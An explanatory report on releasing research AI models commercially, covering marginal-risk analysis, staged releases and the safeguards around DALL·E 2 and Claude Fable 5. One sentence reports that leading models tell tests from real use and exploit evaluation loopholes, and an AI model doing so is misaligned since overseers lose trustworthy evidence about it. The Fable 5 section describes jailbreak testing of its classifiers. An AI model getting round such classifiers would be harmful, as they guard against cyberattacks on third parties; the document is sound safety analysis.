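# Deciding whether to release a research AI model commercially: safety work, misuse risk and licence terms

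## What changes when a research model is licensed commercially?

AI developers often release a new model in stages, first to a limited group that studies it, tests it or uses it for some narrow purpose, and later to businesses and the general public. The later stage is commercial release, which means making the model available for business use, either as a paid service or under a licence that permits commercial use. Some developers do this within a few months, some commercially release only a successor to the model they first showed, and some decide against it. A developer can know roughly who its users are before commercial release, but afterwards there may be millions of them, and a few will want to do harm.

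### Weights, hosting and research access

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Many developers therefore keep the file on servers that they or a partner control, and let users send requests over the internet through a chat page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's). The developer of such a hosted model can monitor traffic, block accounts or shut the model down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever uses the licence permits. Running one can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware took at least eight top-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost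 of servers.

Under a research-only licence, people may study a model but not use it commercially. Meta released its first LLaMA language models on these terms in February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the aim was to help researchers who lacked large computing infrastructure. According to the article *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations had to request access and agree to a noncommercial licence. Once they had the weights, little except the licence limited how they could use them.

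In a research preview, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives a limited group access to learn how people use it. OpenAI ran one in 2022 for DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. According to the *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company gave access to a small number of trusted users in the first month, then let in up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list.

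Other developers choose individually which organisations can use their models. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

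The Glasswing case also shows how hard it is to separate research from commerce. Anthropic called the arrangement a "research preview", but the partners were mostly companies securing their own products, and once their free credits ran out they were to pay commercial prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Solaiman and colleagues list the distinction between research and commerce among their open problems, since research access can inform products and turn into them.

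### The forms of commercial release

The most familiar form of commercial release is the paid service. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards. Anthropic announced that the public could buy access for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners.

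A developer can also license downloadable weights for commercial use. Meta (2023) described Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, as free for both research and commercial use, so "commercial" here refers to what the user may do, not whether the developer charges.

A commercial licence can also change users' rights in what a model produces. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI gave users the right to reprint, sell and merchandise their images, including those they had already made during the research preview. This gave people a reason to make more images and to pay for them, though it did not change what the model could draw. In the same announcement, OpenAI offered 115 extra credits for $15, each good for one request.

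### Release and access

The standard map of these options comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or outside one part of it, can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months.
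3. Hosted: users type into an interface and see what comes back.
4. Cloud-based or API: outside software can call the model, and sometimes adapt it, while the developer tracks use.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: users get everything.

Each level down the list lets outsiders examine the system more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over it. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether access is public or gated, meaning that it approves each user or group.

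Commercial use is separate from the levels on this gradient. A business can pay for a hosted model or run downloaded weights with permission, and a developer can move from research terms to commercial ones without changing level. LLaMA and Llama 2 were both downloadable, but they differed in who could get the weights and what recipients could do with them.

The 2025 paper by Solaiman and colleagues adds a distinction that the gradient leaves out, between release (whether a component is available) and access (whether a given person can use it). They divide access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the skill a user needs, whether the user can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and the licence terms. Utility is what the user gets from the model, such as good output in their own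 language or room for long documents. A fully released model can therefore be out of reach for most people, even when nearly all of them could use a closed model through a good chat page.

A commercial release usually changes all three parts at once. The developer or a cloud partner provides the hardware, someone builds a decent interface, and paying customers ask for more languages and longer inputs. These changes help honest and malicious users alike, so the paper treats wider access as increasing both the benefits and the number of bad actors. It does not measure how much any one variable adds. A developer can use it as a checklist of what a release will change, but needs other evidence to judge whether the change is dangerous.

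### What the step changes in practice

The number of users changes first. OpenAI began the DALL·E 2 preview with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. By September 2022, when it dropped the waiting list, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Access to Mythos-class models widened faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from a handful of organisations to a public version in under three months.

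Commercial licensing also changes who uses the model. Companies build products on it for their own customers, with whom the original developer may never have contact. In *Deployment corrections*, a study of how developers can restrict a model after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out that paid users are easier to identify than these indirect ones. Charging for access can therefore mean that a developer knows more about its direct customers but less about the people who use their products.

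Under a commercial licence, use of the model brings in money, whereas during research access it mostly costs the developer money (Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing). Safeguards that put users off can then visibly reduce income. Solaiman and colleagues observe that refusals and false alarms drive users away, and that competition pushes developers towards faster deployment and less friction. Anthropic accepted some of that friction with Fable 5, whose filters caught harmless requests. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change carried real costs with customers.

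Customers come to depend on a model, and then they resist losing it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this was easy because nobody had yet built anything on them. They expect companies to hesitate once many other products use a model, because shutting it down would break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor. OpenAI met milder resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users revolted and OpenAI reversed its decision within days. OpenAI (2026) finally set the model's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The episode is evidence of how attached customers get, but only weak evidence of what a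 company would do in an emergency, because OpenAI was not withdrawing GPT-4o for being dangerous.

A sale also changes the developer's legal position, because a paying customer has a contract. The contract may promise a minimum uptime, set deadlines for fixing faults, or provide for refunds. O'Brien and colleagues worry that such promises could push a developer to switch a dangerous model back on. They recommend writing exceptions into the contract from the start, along with an express right to restrict or withdraw the model. They also suggest that US rules on recall notices could serve as a guide if the law came to treat a model as a consumer product.

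How far a developer can undo a commercial release depends mostly on where the weights are. If it hosts the model, it can block particular users, slow the rate of requests, remove a feature, forbid a use or shut the model down. Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it and from the restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic complied but objected to the recall of a commercial model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on 1 July. A developer can therefore reverse a hosted release at short notice, but with considerable disruption. A shutdown also cannot retrieve anything harmful that users have already obtained.

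Developers have little control over a model's weights once they are public. A week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted the weights for download on 4chan. Copies appeared on other sites, and Meta sent takedown requests. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider the restrictions it describes largely unenforceable for those models.

### Why "research" and "non-commercial" are not safety categories

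A research-only licence does little to prevent deliberate misuse, so a commercial licence removes little protection against it. Someone intent on fraud or blackmail will not be put off by a clause against commercial use, and if the model leaks, as LLaMA did, they can get a copy without being a customer. Plenty of harm is also non-commercial, such as harassing a former partner with fake images, so the clause would not cover it.

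A ban on commercial use also excludes many users who pose very little risk. It prohibits projects that DALL·E users described to OpenAI, such as illustrations for children's books, art for newsletters and storyboards for films.

A non-commercial licence can still keep an unready model out of some products, such as a medical product made by a well-meaning company, because law-abiding companies obey licences. Research access also tends to involve fewer users and closer attention. Solaiman similarly notes that gated downloads are unreliable, since researchers can pass the weights to colleagues, but are still a barrier. In each case, though, the protection against deliberate misuse comes from vetting or supervision, and a developer can keep both after it starts charging. For example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, at the same price, but offered the version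 with some safeguards lifted only to users it had vetted.

### Three senses of responsibility

People arguing about whether a developer is "responsible" for misuse often treat questions with different answers as one. Suppose a firm licenses an image model and builds an app on it, and a customer uses the app to forge a photograph and blackmail a stranger.

Suppose a blackmailer makes a forgery using a model that a firm licensed from its developer. The blackmailer caused the harm, but the firm and the developer contributed to it if the forgery would not have happened without them. Whether either had a duty to prevent it depends on what each could foresee and do. The firm could have filtered requests, and so could the developer if it hosted the model. If the developer had handed over the weights, it could have acted only before release, when training the model and deciding whether to license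 it. Who is liable, meaning whom a court or regulator can punish or order to pay, depends on local law and the contracts, and may be one of the three or all of them.

A company can have a duty even where it has caused no harm. Anthropic said the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that prompted the June order had exposed nothing that weaker models could not also produce, but the company still trained a new classifier (a separate model that blocks risky requests) to stop it. A company can also have no liability where many people would see a duty. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing thought professionals should be responsible for downstream misuse of a system they had released publicly. The question was about ethics, so the result is little guide to what a court would decide.

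Selling a model creates more ways for it to contribute to harm. It also strengthens the case that the developer has a duty to prevent that harm, because the developer now profits from the model's use. The usual objection, that toolmakers are not responsible for every crime their customers commit, is fair for hammers but weaker for hosted models, whose developers can see and refuse customers' requests. This difference comes more from the developer's control than from the sale.

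### Three transitions

In the cases below, only OpenAI commercialised the same model it had first opened for research. Meta and Anthropic commercialised successors, and Anthropic said at the outset that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

| Transition | Research access | Commercial release |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022: research preview, hosted | 20 July 2022: paid hosted beta by invitation, with rights to sell images; September 2022: open sign-up |
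| LLaMA to Llama 2 | 24 February 2023: weights on request, research-only licence | 18 July 2023: downloadable weights, licence permitting commercial use |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 | 7 April 2026: vetted partners, hosted | 9 June 2026: paid hosted service, open to the public |

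## How is the risk of misuse judged before a commercial release?

A developer preparing a commercial release tries to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the harm the release would add beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The comparison matters because people forged photographs, ran scams and broke into computers long before generative AI, and they will continue whatever any one developer decides. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step method for open-weight models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), comparing the risks of these models with those of other existing technologies, including closed models.

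### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst considers one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's worked examples is making sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst describes the misuse, who would commit it and what resources they have. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
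2. **Establish the existing risk.** People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques.
3. **List the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Little prevents anyone from running the software at home.
4. **Look for evidence of added harm.** Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared such a version, non-experts found it much easier to use than Photoshop. Real victims had already come forward.
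5. **Judge how easily society could defend itself.** Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible. Cracking down on versions tailored for abuse, and on the images themselves, was.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, people will go on misusing models that are already out, even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, but they reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They noted that this conclusion assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence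 would not shift dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions matter for the attacks of autumn 2026, described below.

They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They did not call those studies wrong, because added risk may exist even if an incomplete analysis fails to show it.

The assessed risk depends heavily on the baseline. For a model moving from research access to a paid service, a sensible baseline is the same model staying in research access while competitors sell what they already sell. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with a more restricted release if the analyst checks how well its restrictions work, which is difficult. NTIA acknowledged that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and thought the protections on closed models might turn out to add a lot.

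### A rough formula

Much of this fits into one multiplication:

*added harm = users × share who would misuse the model × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success*

In a hypothetical example, a commercial model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 100 people, are malicious. With the model, 3% of them succeed in doing harm, and without it 1% would have. The release therefore causes two extra successes, and if each does $1 million of damage, the added harm is $2 million. Blaming the model for all three successes would overstate its effect by half, while dismissing the risk because such crimes happen anyway would ignore the two that the release caused.

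With 1,000 research users and the same rates, we would expect 0.1 malicious users and 0.002 extra successes, or one extra success for every 500 such research phases. The expected harm from the commercial release is therefore a thousand times as great, even with the same model and safeguards. The real ratio is probably higher, because developers screen research users.

The formula has three weaknesses. It counts one attempt per person, though a model that makes attacks easy may lead the same person to try a hundred times. It also uses an average success rate, which does not distinguish an expert who hardly needs the model from a beginner who would never have tried without it. And where one success could kill thousands of people, the last factor dominates the result and the success rates are very hard to measure.

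Kapoor and colleagues say their risk framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not count what is lost by withholding a model. The benefits they list for open models include innovation, scientific research, competition, transparency and a wider say in how models should behave. The framework also misses risks that nobody has thought of yet.

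In the invented example, the 999,900 honest users would need to gain just over $2 each, on average, to outweigh $2 million of harm. Most useful products provide that much. If a single success did $10 billion of damage, each honest user would need to gain about $20,000, which almost no product could provide. The benefits should also be counted as marginal, as in NTIA's analysis, which compared marginal benefits with marginal risks. A customer who could buy an equally good model elsewhere gains little from this one. Even when the gains outweigh the harm, the result can be unfair, because the person in a forged image gets nothing from the customers' gains.

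### What a quiet research phase proves

Seeing no serious misuse during research access is weak evidence that few users would seriously misuse the model. If a share *p* of users would misuse it, the chance that a group of *n* users contains no misuser is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if none of *n* users misuses the model, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

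For 10,000 research users, the limit is 0.03%, which would mean 300 misusers among a million commercial users, three times as many as in the invented example above. If the true rate were the example's 1 in 10,000, a research phase with 10,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no misusers, and one with 1,000 users would have a 90% chance. The developer would need about 30,000 research users, none of whom misused the model, to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

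Even this calculation assumes that the developer notices every case of misuse. If it notices only half, the limit doubles. The calculation also assumes that commercial users will resemble the research users, which is very doubtful when the developer chose the research users for their good character or credentials. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Testers would then uncover a wider range of uses and worry less about losing access if they shared unflattering results. But few boards would knowingly admit fraudsters, so the testers would still differ from commercial users in that respect.

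Misuse is easier to find once a product has many users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so the figure is a minimum that includes only the people it caught.

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried to learn from gradually releasing GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. When it announced the model in February, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (weights), because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with automated abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion were out by November.

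The delay was meant to give OpenAI time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and society time to adapt. OpenAI studied the model between stages, internally and with outside partners. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far". That finding, together with what OpenAI had learned about beneficial uses and from its partners, helped persuade it to publish the two largest versions.

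OpenAI could not normally watch how people used the downloaded weights, so it could find only misuse that left traces elsewhere, and a convincing fake email may leave none. At each stage of the release, the public had also used only smaller versions of the model than the one OpenAI was about to publish. A lack of misuse with a weak model is only modest evidence that a stronger one won't be misused, particularly if misuse becomes worthwhile only once the writing is good enough.

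A staged release also takes time, which a developer may not have. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Capability thresholds

When a single case of misuse might be catastrophic, developers cannot wait for cases to occur before judging the risk. Some therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed, and test each new model against them.

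OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

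Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

These definitions can change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

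The weapons thresholds account for marginal risk because they are based on how much a model helps people who could not otherwise make such weapons. The Critical level in cybersecurity is defined by what the model can do, and it does not change however many competitors sell something similar. Neither kind of threshold requires the developer to guess how many of its customers are malicious, which is a great practical advantage.

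A threshold, however, treats a gradual increase in danger as a single step. A model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and may have far more users. Thresholds for catastrophic harm also don't help with everyday misuse, such as scams and forged nude photographs, so the developer still needs something like the formula for those risks.

Test results can also be ambiguous. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 while it still could not rule out critical abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Doubt is a sensible reason for caution when the potential harm is so large. The tests are also becoming less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

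### Evidence from a biology laboratory

Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question to date. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

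The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74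 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The formula uses the success rate with the model minus the rate without it. This trial was designed to measure that difference, but its estimate is very imprecise. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the core tasks runs from a success rate about 5 percentage points lower with AI to one about 11 points higher.

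The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as AI turning most beginners into competent virologists, but a developer could not cite it to show that AI has no effect.

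The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to. But a real attacker might be better at getting help from AI and might have more than eight weeks. Developers would need to repeat such trials with current models and people of varying skill, which is slow and expensive when a new model arrives every few months.

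Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet to get the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. The laboratory trial fits that view, since many participants with access to both AI and the internet still could not complete the work.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

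For cybersecurity, there is now evidence from real attacks. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI. The attackers use software that other people designed for authorised security testing, and which lets an AI system work through an attack largely by itself. They combine it with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

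The UK cyber agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an AI agent only basic instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries.

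These attacks show that the formula handles repeated attempts poorly. If an attack costs a tenth as much, the same criminals can attack many more organisations, even if each attempt is no likelier to succeed. Hackers could already exploit such flaws, so an analyst who asked only about that might have concluded that AI added almost nothing. A better formula would count the attempts made with and without the model, as well as the people. The illegal resellers are a separate problem, because their customers do not appear on the developer's list of users.

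The attacks also cast doubt on the assumptions behind Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published on 22 September, Martin (2026) reported a warning from David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin also noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security patches. Two months later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September, so the quiet summer had not been proof of safety.

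None of this evidence measures the harm, and the NCSC did not attribute the rise to the release of any particular model. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen, and that for now the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect. These points are relevant to the fifth step of the marginal-risk method, ease of defence. But many organisations have left known flaws open for years, so a developer should base its estimate on the defences that victims are likely to have rather than assume good practice.

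### Small increments that add up

A common objection to judging models by marginal risk is that a series of small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 1% of the time, and that ten developers then release models one after another, each raising the success rate by a fifth of the previous rate. Every developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, but after the tenth release attackers succeed about 6.2% of the time.

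*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities, but argues that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow. Better reasoning makes a model more practical to misuse if prompts can still bypass its safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. The paper gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example and proposes explicit triggers for evaluating such changes.

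Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the tenth developer is choosing between a total risk of 5.2% and one of 6.2%. Withholding its model would not bring the risk back down to 1%, so it would be odd to judge its decision as though it could. This seems right for the single decision, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total, and ten careful developers can still produce a bad result together.

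One partial remedy is to use a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, as OpenAI did when it chose the tools of 2021 for its biology threshold. The tenth developer would then have to report a sixfold increase, even though it caused only the last part. Another is for someone other than the developers to track the total increase. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to keep evaluating open-weight models and build the capacity to respond, rather than restrict the weights. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, this includes measuring how long abilities in the leading proprietary models take to appear in open ones.

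Developers also need to be careful about which competing models they compare their own with. If two companies each justify a release by saying that the other is about to release something similar, both may release models that neither would have released alone. A competitor's hosted model is not a fair baseline for publishing weights, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

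## What safety work is done before a research preview becomes a paid service?

After estimating the risk of a commercial release, a developer can try to reduce that risk before sales begin. It can alter the training data or teach the model to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can also add filters, monitor use, and restrict some abilities to vetted users. OpenAI used most of these methods with DALL·E 2 in 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI used them again in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which could do far more damage if misused.

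### DALL·E 2

OpenAI did some of the safety work before anyone outside the company had used DALL·E 2. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones before training. It deliberately made these classifiers too strict, because teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget. The classifiers removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

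To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit imagery, but when asked for "a ceo", it produced almost only men. The unfiltered model had also produced more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the original images more often showed women in a sexualised way, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

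To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had removed too often. In its toy example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. That leaves twice as many cats as dogs, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, another classifier estimated the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, and OpenAI gave the image a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). An image with a *p* of 0.8 counted four times. Reweighting shrank the change in the frequency of both words to about 1%.

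Captions only roughly predict what a model will draw, and some of the bias remained. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made its filters less selective for the next model, which reduced the bias against images of women.

By 18 May, early in the preview, users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. That makes at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

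This low rate has the usual weaknesses of evidence from a research phase. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic images with faces, so the rate was little guide to how people would behave without that request. Forged images were a major worry at the time. Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI had guarded the model closely for fear that people would use it to spread disinformation. By September, users were making 2 million images a day. If they downloaded or shared them all, even the May rate would mean up to 300 confirmed violations a day.

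During the preview, OpenAI started rejecting attempts to depict public figures and uploads that contained realistic faces, made its filters more accurate and refined its monitoring. In July, it added a technique to make images of people more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The change did nothing to prevent misuse, but OpenAI counted it among the improvements that gave it the confidence to invite more people.

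All of this happened before the paid beta began on 20 July, when OpenAI started inviting a million people from its waiting list over the following weeks. At the May pace of 1,000 people a week, inviting that many would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI had therefore built its main restrictions during the preview, but had not tested them with nearly as many people as were about to use them.

Some of the work continued after OpenAI started charging. When it dropped the waiting list on 28 September, OpenAI said that lessons from real use had helped it, over the past months, to improve its filters against sexual and violent content and build new ways to detect and stop misuse. In November, it took the last commercial step and let other companies build the model into their own products. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), more than 3 million people were using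 DALL·E by then, and the company assured developers that built-in filters would handle the difficult parts of moderation.

This order was defensible for an image generator because the damage from any one image is usually limited, even though a better filter next month can't undo a forged photograph. Forgers could also use rival generators. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion lacked the same filters and could produce faces and pornography. A developer has less room to learn from its mistakes when one customer could use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

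### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted defenders in April 2026, it said it hoped to eventually offer the same level of ability to everyone, once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It launched Fable 5 nine weeks later.

The underlying model had not become safer in the meantime. Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5, was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic was then selling to the public. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on the new classifiers around it.

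The cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

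When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Companies that call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Falling back to an older model inconveniences honest users less than a refusal would, and it limits the marginal risk because malicious users get only the help that Anthropic was already selling. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers caught cyber tasks so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no additional help. In one set of tests, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, although only after an average of 27 turns.

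That conclusion depends on how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to make its models complete a set of mostly simple hacking tasks. The attacker got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of the tasks, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public contest without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. But Anthropic acknowledged that the contestants had attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself, and had worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face.

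The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had only a few days with the final safeguards but made more progress. Its testers got the model to answer individual forbidden questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by the time its testers needed, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

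Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. That is a reasonable aim if the company notices in time. Anthropic said the business data it had begun to retain would help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers still had reason to be wary. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described safety monitoring and potential government visibility as "now adjacent concepts".

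### What the Fable 5 filters cost honest users

According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The company said customers in those sessions got nearly the full performance of Mythos 5. But the figure is an average across very different users, and a virologist might trigger a classifier far more often than someone drafting sales letters.

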